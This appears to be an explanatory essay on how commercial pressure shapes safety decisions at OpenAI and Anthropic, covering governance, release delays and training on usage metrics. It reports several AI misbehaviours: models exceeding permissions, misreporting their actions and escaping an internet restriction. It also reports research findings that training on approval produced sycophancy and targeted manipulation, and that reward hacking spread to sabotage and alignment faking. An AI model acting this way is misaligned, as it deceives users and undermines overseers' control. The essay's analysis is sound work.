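Taking power from investors leaves more of it with founders, directors or trustees, but gives none to the people a company might harm. A Delaware benefit corporation must consider those people's interests, but they can't sue its directors if they don't. Shareholders can sue, but courts defer heavily to directors, and shareholders have little reason to complain about a profitable risk.

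Anthropic's Trust has a similar gap. Anthropic and groups of large, long-standing shareholders can enforce the Trust's terms in court, according to the company's legal advisers. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that shareholders might sue trustees who damaged the business but would be unlikely to sue those who allowed an unsafe but profitable strategy.

State attorneys general have a public duty to oversee OpenAI's Foundation and can enforce its charitable purpose. They need information to do this, but Aprill notes that OpenAI doesn't have to publish much about its governance. Musk's case shows that a donor who waits too long to sue can lose the chance to have a court examine whether a charity has kept to its purpose.

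Investors sometimes want more caution than founders do. Because Mark Zuckerberg controls the shareholder vote at Meta, the company could ignore shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and it resisted them for years. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. It is unknown whether those shareholders would have prevented the harm.

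## What AI companies did when speed and safety conflicted

The legal structures of OpenAI and Anthropic allow their leaders to put safety ahead of profit. How often they have done so depends on decisions such as how long to test a model, when to release it and whether to keep an expensive promise.

No one can observe either company without commercial pressure, so observers have to judge each decision by how well it fits different explanations. Suppose a model does badly in safety tests. A company that cared only about profit might still withhold it 40% of the time to avoid customer complaints, while a company that put safety first might withhold it 80% of the time. If someone thought the two descriptions were equally likely, seeing a company withhold such a model should raise their estimate that it puts safety first from 50% to 67%.

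Now suppose the model does well, and the profit-driven company would release it 95% of the time and the safety-first company 80%. Seeing a release lowers the chance that the company is safety-first only from 50% to 46%. These percentages are invented, but real decisions are also informative only when the two kinds of company would act differently.

The public also sees a skewed sample of these decisions. Companies announce delays that reflect well on them, former employees describe launches that seemed careless, and most ordinary decisions are never made public.

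### Rewritten safety policies

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a dangerous model needs before release. Under a new clause, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and determine that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

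The clause allowing OpenAI to weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a model without them has a rationale unrelated to money. If the rival's model will already help anyone who wants to build a weapon, OpenAI's safeguards inconvenience its customers and stop few attacks. But every rival can reason the same way, so one careless release could lower the standard across the industry. The clause is evidence of how OpenAI expects to respond to competition, but it only gives permission and doesn't show that the company has weakened a safeguard.

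Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the policy, first published in 2023, the company had promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In the revision, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what rivals did. It also separated the steps it would take alone from those it recommended for the whole industry, and added regular public reports on risk.

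Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the result could be "a world that is less safe". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic alone stopped training models. A charity that built AI could make the same argument, because the argument depends on what rivals would do, not on profit. However, Anthropic had raised $30 billion that same month from investors who stood to lose a lot from a pause.

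Both explanations predict the revision, so it gives little reason to favor one over the other. But the old promise mattered most when stopping would be expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it as such cases were becoming more likely.

### Days instead of months for testing

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models, compared with several months in the past. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a later model. The *Washington Post* had reported in 2024 that OpenAI squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date.

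OpenAI said it had automated much of the work. That could be true, because a program can ask a model more questions in an afternoon than a team of people can in a month. But some dangers take time to find even with automated tools. For example, testers may have to train a model further on specialised data and then test it again to learn the most help it could give a bioweapon maker.

The number of days is therefore a poor measure of how thorough the tests were, and the order of events is better evidence. If a company sets the launch date first and fits the tests into the time left, a bad result is less likely to change the date. The people who described the GPT-4o launch to the *Post* said OpenAI had set the date first and fitted the tests around it, while OpenAI denied cutting corners.

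### What 6% of research computing measures

Computing power is easier to measure than a company's concern for safety. On 17 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that safety work had used about 6% of the computing power it spent on AI research from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

The 6% is safety's share of research computing only, so it excludes the computing used to answer customers' questions. If research took half of all Anthropic's computing, safety research would have taken 3% of the total. The figure also depends on how Anthropic classified its projects. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* reports that Anthropic counted computing as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. If 10% of research computing was of this kind,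 assigning half of it to safety would raise the share from 6% to 11%.

Some safety research needs people more than chips, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* points out. A team that spends a month reading transcripts of a model's mistakes may use almost no computing. The share of computing also doesn't measure how good the work was or show whether managers acted on it.

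A second figure, 12%, is harder to interpret because news outlets describe it differently. The Indian Express and Business Today report that 12% of the research computing used by AI agents working on AI research went to safety. EconoTimes reports that those agents used 12% of all research computing.

One week's figure from one company can't show that commercial pressure lowered the share. That would take a series of such figures, or the same figure from a laboratory with no investors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its numbers to shift if AI companies coordinated on a slower pace, which implies that its present choices depend partly on its rivals. Money need not be the reason, because a company might also want to stay ahead of rivals it considers less careful.

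Anthropic's prospectus doesn't state how much the company spends on safety research, according to Wang and Soni of Reuters. In it, Anthropic calls the work "resource-intensive" and the returns on it uncertain.

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years, to a team working on how to control AI much more capable than people. *Fortune* reported in 2024 that the team never received close to that amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI dissolved the team that May, and Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Office politics may also have mattered, since the other leader, Ilya Sutskever, had voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman six months earlier.

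### September 2026

#### A resignation and a call to slow down

Jacob Coxon, who worked on pre-training at Anthropic, announced his resignation on Tuesday 8 September. Reporter.gr, summarising an article in the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that he had joined Anthropic from OpenAI earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety. He found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere but came to believe that no company could build AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

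Coxon wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He argued that researchers can see the dangers but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe.

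Another safety employee, Drake Thomas, wrote that they would give up all their Anthropic shares for a 1% better chance of survival, Hindustan Times reports. That trade was hypothetical, but Coxon did give up a job at one of the world's most valuable companies. His sincerity is therefore hard to doubt, though he could still be wrong about the cause.

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling on the industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the whole internet.

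He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Amodei did not promise in the essay that Anthropic would stop releasing models. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

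Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A wish to protect its lead could explain the call for a general slowdown, though not the commitment to admit evaluators, which does nothing to hold back rivals. But admitting evaluators costs far less than delaying a product, so a profit-driven company could have made the same commitment for its reputation.

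Altman said the same weekend that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026, citing safety and calling it an "ill-advised moment" to do so. Sceptics suspected the reasons were financial, which is plausible given OpenAI's heavy losses.

#### The fall in AI shares

AI-related shares fell around the world on Monday 14 September. Early in the day, an index of American chip companies was down 6% and the Nasdaq 100 was down 1.7%, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm*. Some losses had shrunk by the close, when Nvidia was down 3.3%, AMD 4% and a fund that follows the Nasdaq 0.5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). SoftBank, a large shareholder in OpenAI, lost 11%.

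Roytburg (2026) reported in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that shares in Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose while some other AI shares fell. Roytburg's explanation is that investors were separating companies that sell AI equipment from companies that buy it and could profit by spending less.

The sell-off suggests that investors took a possible slowdown seriously and that chipmakers had the most to lose from one. It doesn't show how much Anthropic or OpenAI would have lost, because neither was publicly traded. Analysts told the Los Angeles Times (*Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, 2026) that the two companies' existing models would keep earning money during a pause in training, and one analyst expected no material slowdown.

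#### The release of Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the company noted that this was its first release since it had asked for a slower pace. Outside evaluators, including METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, had tested it. The model had the best score so far on Anthropic's main alignment test, which uses thousands of simulated situations, and was much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic sends most cybersecurity requests to an older model.

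If those results are right, withholding Opus 5.5 would have left customers using models that were more likely to overstep their limits. Anthropic also said Opus 5.5 performed about as well on most work as Claude Fable 5.1, a model it already sold. A new model can therefore be safer than the one it replaces without being much more capable than the best models already available.

The test results should be read with some caution. Anthropic's own prospectus warns that models may notice when someone is evaluating them, which limits what the company can learn about their safety.

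Money was certainly a reason to release the model. Wang and Soni report that the prospectus attributes customers' usage, and so revenue, to new models, which implies that delays cost the company money. It also describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. But the launch is weak evidence of hypocrisy, because a company that put safety first might well have released a model with these results too. Training a much more capable model at full speed would have been stronger evidence, but Anthropic soon announced a delay to that training.

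### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because the model had done badly in internal safety tests. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave users a false account of what it had done.

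The same model had become better at finishing difficult work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that OpenAI had reduced "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is done. An agent that pushes through obstacles is more useful, but some of those obstacles are limits that the user set on purpose. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying of safety and alignment that "there's a trade-off".

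This is a better test of OpenAI's priorities than a launch after good results, because the company had a product, a launch date and a developer conference the next day where it could promote the product. A profit-driven company could still have made the same choice. Businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, so market pressure would have discouraged releasing the model. OpenAI was also under scrutiny for the attack on Hugging Face, and another embarrassing incident could have hurt it more than a missed launch.

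On 20 September a different OpenAI model, still in training, got round a restriction on internet access and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had added precautions. OpenAI had also paused training after the Hugging Face attack and later resumed it.

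OpenAI still had the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, to sell while it waited. That model also had worrying test results. When the UK government's AI Security Institute tested it on simulated computer networks before release, the model carried out an unauthorised attack on a software supplier in 29.2% of attempts. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of attempts, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

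The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have realised that the networks weren't real. OpenAI could reasonably have thought that the safeguards made GPT-6 Astra acceptable. Still, bad results stopped one launch and not the other, so OpenAI does have a bar for release, but evidently test results alone don't determine it. By December OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers waited about two months at most for a successor.

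### Models that Anthropic restricted or delayed

#### Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to sell it to the public because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. Anthropic gave access to selected organisations, which could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar model. In June it began selling a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

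The stated danger was at least partly real. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

Amodei later said that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes this and adds that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement. The restriction was therefore imperfect, but one group gaining access is much less dangerous than selling the model to everyone.

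Anthropic may have benefited commercially from restricting the model. Calling a product too powerful to sell is memorable advertising, and limiting access to a large model loses a company less revenue when it is short of computing power, as Anthropic was later in the year. These benefits would make the decision less costly than it looks, but four months is a long time to keep the industry's best model mostly off the market for publicity.

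#### The delayed training run

On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), he said the company wanted to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable.

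UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the start was pushed back from November to January. Dozens of engineers had already moved from capability work to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for part of the lost time.

Although Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause alone nine months earlier, it still delayed alone in this case. The company now decides case by case. Outsiders never saw the original schedule, as Tech Trenches objects, and Anthropic judges for itself when the work is good enough. But the prospectus had mentioned a delay of more than a month in October, and a false statement there could expose the company to lawsuits. So the delay probably happened, but outsiders can't easily tell how much difference it made.

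Some of it also served Anthropic's business. The weights are the company's most valuable property, so even a firm with no interest in safety would pay to protect them from theft. Reassigning engineers to alignment is harder to explain as a business decision.

Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the essay, though index funds had to buy them that day for an unrelated reason. Tech Trenches also finds it suspicious that Anthropic's warnings so often come close to a product launch or fundraising event. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if a company has one such event a month and "close" means within ten days on either side, about 70% of all days count as close.

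In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the business in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't. Some safety researchers are much harsher. In Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, says that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed.

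The same facts can support both Adler's view and Amodei's. Amodei concedes that a company at the front speeds up the whole field. A six-week delay is large compared with a lead of a few months but small compared with years of helping to set the pace. Records of individual delays cannot show how fast rivals would have moved without Anthropic.

### Military uses that Anthropic refused

In early 2026, Anthropic risked a contract worth up to $200 million in a dispute with the US Department of Defense. The company had already put Claude on the military's classified networks, and the department wanted to be able to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. It argued that the first would threaten civil liberties and that AI models weren't yet reliable enough for the second.

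The department gave Anthropic until the evening of 27 February to agree, and the company publicly refused the day before. About an hour before the deadline, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After the deadline, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which could stop military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

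The contract was worth at most about 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The label put far more revenue at risk, since many large businesses also sell to the military. A company that cared only about next year's revenue would probably have given in, so the refusal is among the strongest evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept a serious loss.

The refusal may also have brought some of the money back. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store within days, and refusing probably helped Anthropic keep and recruit staff who would have objected to the work. Its leaders couldn't have counted on that when they refused. But the case concerns how a customer may use a model, not how fast Anthropic builds the next one, where it could lose the lead by giving way to a rival.

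OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the same day. Altman said it contained similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but critics doubted that the wording was as strict. The two companies made different choices about the same potential customer in the same week. This is about the closest the record comes to a controlled comparison, but it is still a poor one because OpenAI was negotiating after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. It suggests that commercial pressure leaves companies some room to choose, and that refusing has less effect when a competitor is ready to take the contract.

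## How business goals enter a model's training

For a company's business goals to make its AI models worse, four things have to be true:

1. The company's revenue depends on something it can measure, such as how many people use its chatbot every day.
2. That measure, or a close relative of it, enters the training signal.
3. Training on it produces harmful behaviour.
4. The behaviour spreads beyond the task on which the model learned it.

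The first three are enough to make a product harmful. The fourth is relevant to a larger fear that a model trained to please people or pass tests will become untrustworthy in other ways.

### Counting the people who come back

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that the company hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, said this was controversial at the time because, until then, the priority had been demonstrations that impressed people. By April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure.

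OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people got what they came for. It also says the company tracks whether people return, because that shows ChatGPT is useful. But people return to tools that flatter them as well as to tools that help them, and the return rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all OpenAI staff, saying that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure so far and that a new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. There is good evidence, then, that managers treat usage of a consumer chatbot as a business goal. The case is weaker for models that businesses rent by the token, because a business can compare what it pays with the work it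 gets.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. When one user asked, as a joke, whether to open a café serving soggy cereal, it replied that the idea had potential.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

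A small change in the balance between signals can reverse which answer training favors. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 in users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and users' ratings for 20%, the frank answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If the split is 60% to 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8.

Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. It also did well in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers, however, said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the users who had tried it liked it, a decision the company later called "the wrong call".

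Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that engineers made many versions of the update and tested a handful on users. Four employees said the winning version, known internally as HH, was the one whose answers users preferred and that made them more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too prone to prolonging conversations and praising users.

A usage measure can therefore shape a model by being part of the training score, as the thumbs ratings were, or by helping the company choose which finished version to release, as the return rate did. Choosing between versions is a weaker influence, but it still matters. Suppose five versions differ by similar amounts in how useful and how flattering they are, and both qualities raise the return rate equally. If the company picks the version with the highest return rate, that version will be more flattering than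 a randomly chosen one about 73% of the time, instead of 50%. This would happen even if the company had never trained any of the versions on users' approval.

OpenAI's most vocal users complained at once, and late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release. Anthropic had already developed such a test in 2022.

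OpenAI has not shown how much of the change came from the thumbs ratings. The version it restored, from late March, was one of the updates that Altman called "too sycophant-y and annoying", so the signal added in April can't explain all of the sycophancy.

It is also unclear how far money was responsible. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a lab with no interest in profit would want to know that too. Still, the company preferred a version that brought people back, even though the staff whose job was to judge its tone objected. This is the best-documented case of a usage measure affecting how a widely used model behaved.

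### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) says the ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August and help to pay for the free version. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* later reported more than 100,000 advertisers and 83 countries. Advertising income is still small, at about 2.5% of OpenAI's revenue according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue*, which works out at roughly a dollar a year for each weekly user.

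Advertising changes which kinds of use are profitable. Suppose each answer costs one cent of computing. A subscriber who pays $20 a month leaves the company with $19 after 100 answers and $10 after 1,000, so the company wants people to subscribe but doesn't gain when they talk more. Now suppose that a quarter of the answers given to a free user carry an advertisement worth 5 cents. Each answer then brings in an average of 1.25 cents, so the company gains an average of 0.25 cents from each extra question.

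The analytics firm Similarweb estimated that about 26% of ChatGPT's answers carried an advertisement, close to the quarter in this example. But the advertisements appear when a person seems ready to buy something. A long conversation about loneliness uses computing power and earns little, so advertising gives OpenAI more reason to steer a conversation towards shopping than to prolong it.

That incentive affects the model only if something connects the advertisements to its training. According to Mint's *OpenAI's ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days*, OpenAI says that it labels advertisements, keeps them separate from the answers and doesn't let them influence what the chatbot writes. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that infers what a user wants over several turns of a conversation, and an auction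 that selects which advertisement appears. If OpenAI keeps that system separate from the training of the model that answers, advertising revenue doesn't enter the training signal. Neither report offers evidence that advertising revenue has entered it.

If OpenAI compared two versions of ChatGPT and kept the one that earned more from advertising, that revenue would shape ChatGPT's answers even if the model was never trained on it. An outsider could not easily detect this. OpenAI also plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT, which could make it harder to tell answers from advertisements.

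### Training models to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when the training signal is commercial or political success. They used two small open models of about 8 billion weights each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

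For each product, candidate or article, the model being trained wrote two messages. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played 20 characters, who each chose the message they preferred. El and Zou then trained the first model in one of two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, it learned from the message that most characters chose. In text feedback, it also learned to predict the characters' comments on both messages. Training used 1,024 items for each task, and testing used another 1,024.

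Each trained model then competed against its untrained version in front of the simulated audience. A model that had learned nothing useful would win 50% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points above 50% each model's win rate was.

| Task | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | +0.1 | +0.5 | +6.3 | +5.9 |
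| Elections | +2.4 | +3.0 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| Social media | +5.4 | +7.5 | +2.8 | +2.4 |

A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for five kinds of problem. The next table gives the percentage of messages in which it found one.

| Problem | Model | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
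| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

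Problems became more common in nine of the ten rows, which supports the idea that training for success can make a model less honest. The paper's abstract makes the effect look neater than it was by pairing a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the sales figure comes from rejection fine-tuning and the deception figure from text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, deception rose by only 5.7%.

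The abstract's election figures come from two different models. Llama had the 4.9% gain in votes, but the 22.3% rise in disinformation and the 12.5% rise in populism came from a version of Qwen that gained only 2.4 points. The social media figures all come from a single model. The gains in sales, votes and social media engagement are percentage points above an even split in a simulated contest, so a "6.3% increase in sales" means that the trained model won 56.3% of the time.

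Some of the large percentages describe small numbers of messages. In the most striking result, Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 188.6%, from about 17 problem posts in 1,024 to 49. Its misleading sales pitches rose by 57%, from about 9 to 15, although the training barely improved its sales. El and Zou repeated the checks three times but did not repeat the training, so chance differences between training runs could explain changes of this size.

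Llama's social media posts became more popular while their disinformation fell by 15–29%, so a model doesn't always have to invent things to win over an audience.

The label "disinformation" is also broader than it sounds. The check only flags messages containing a number that wasn't in the source. One post reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article gave the figure as at least 78. The check might also flag harmless arithmetic, while it would miss an invented quotation. For populism, the check flags charged phrases such as "take back", which an honest candidate may use.

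When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and place instead of by short biographies, the models again became more persuasive. Misrepresentation rose by an average of 18% and populism by 19%. But election disinformation did not rise on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by about 6%. The findings on misrepresentation and populism are therefore more robust than those on disinformation and unsafe encouragement.

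Real people also preferred the trained model's pitches. In 925 choices, 38 participants picked the pitches from Llama trained with text feedback 56.2% of the time, close to the simulated result. But the participants couldn't compare a pitch with the actual product, and a customer who was promised a silicone watch case and receives a plastic one may return it. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could penalise invented claims. The experiment also had no model trained on randomly chosen messages, which would have shown how much of the change came from training for success.

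### Training on users' approval

Unlike a writer of sales pitches, a model that talks with people can learn which person will approve of what. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with simulated users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They point out that companies have good reasons to train on such ratings, which are free and fit the commercial aim of keeping users satisfied.

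They began with a version of Llama that its developers had already trained to be safe, and which behaved well in almost all of the test conversations. After a few rounds of training on users' approval, it behaved badly in several settings:

- When users asked for help booking a trip and the booking system failed, the model told them that the booking had succeeded.
- When users were unsure about a harmful step, such as taking up smoking, it left out the drawbacks and made them more likely to go ahead.
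- When users asked about politics, it agreed with them strongly, however extreme their views.
- When users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, it encouraged them.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of the users approve of harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Suppose that, out of 100 users, 98 approve only of honest advice and 2 approve only of encouragement. A model that gives everyone honest advice gets 98 approvals, and one that encourages everyone gets 2. A model that treats the two groups differently gets all 100. A manager who looked only at the average would see satisfaction rise from 98% to 100%.

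This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on averages, as OpenAI did in its A/B test. Existing tests for sycophancy and toxic language also barely detected the change, because they didn't include the kind of user the model had learned to treat differently.

Williams and colleagues found no reliable remedy. Mixing in safety examples hardly reduced the harm, even at 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to filter out harmful training conversations worked better, but not in every setting. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk people out of travelling instead.

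The experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often. The researchers chose situations where they expected trouble, and no real people took part. They call the harmful-decisions setting unrealistic because the simulated users enjoyed the results and rated the chatbot accordingly. A real developer would also combine users' ratings with other signals, as OpenAI did. However, the result held for larger models from a different family and for users the researchers had not explicitly described as gullible.

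### What happens to the people who use it

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The chatbot had told one person that he was living in a computer simulation and another that he had discovered a formula that would break the internet. Accounts like these can't show how many of the people would have become ill without the chatbot. The April update also can't explain most of the cases, because all users had it for only a few days.

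OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people in any large population will show such signs, so the estimate doesn't show how many people the chatbot harmed.

In a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already lonely may have talked to it more. The study also didn't measure how much the chatbot flattered its users.

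A better test would give some people a flattering version of the model and similar people a frank one, then compare how they were doing some months later. In its April 2025 A/B test, OpenAI compared people using different versions, but measured their ratings, preferences and use, not their well-being.

### When gaming one task spreads to others

Businesses also pay for models that write code, so developers train models on coding tasks with automatic scoring. A model may learn to cheat on these tasks, like the program that printed stored answers to ten tests. Researchers call this reward hacking.

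*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) of Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also did worse things. They sabotaged research on AI safety, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their trainers' aims, though nobody had trained them to.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also found a counterintuitive remedy. When they told the model during training that gaming the task was acceptable, it still learned to game the task, but the wider misbehaviour mostly didn't follow. This method, called inoculation prompting, may work because a model that has permission to game a task isn't learning to break rules when it does so, much as bluffing at poker doesn't make someone a liar.

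Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. Models that learned to game coding tasks became more misaligned on other tests, while models that had permission to game them scored about the same as models that had never gamed anything. The researchers then tried giving permission in advance by training a model on about 56,000 made-up documents that presented gaming as compatible with good behaviour. The model then described gaming favourably, but later training made it more misaligned than if it had never seen the documents. A model's statements about its values are therefore a poor guide to how later training will change it.

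Other results are less consistent. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with four open models at the UK government's AI Security Institute. When the instructions described the loopholes, all four models learned to use them in most versions of the training, but the wider misbehaviour varied a great deal. In its worst run, the smallest model framed a human colleague in 71% of trials of one test, but its average across all six tests was about 15%. The largest model hardly changed in the basic version of the experiment. According to Jose and Stastny, the institute's researchers also found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

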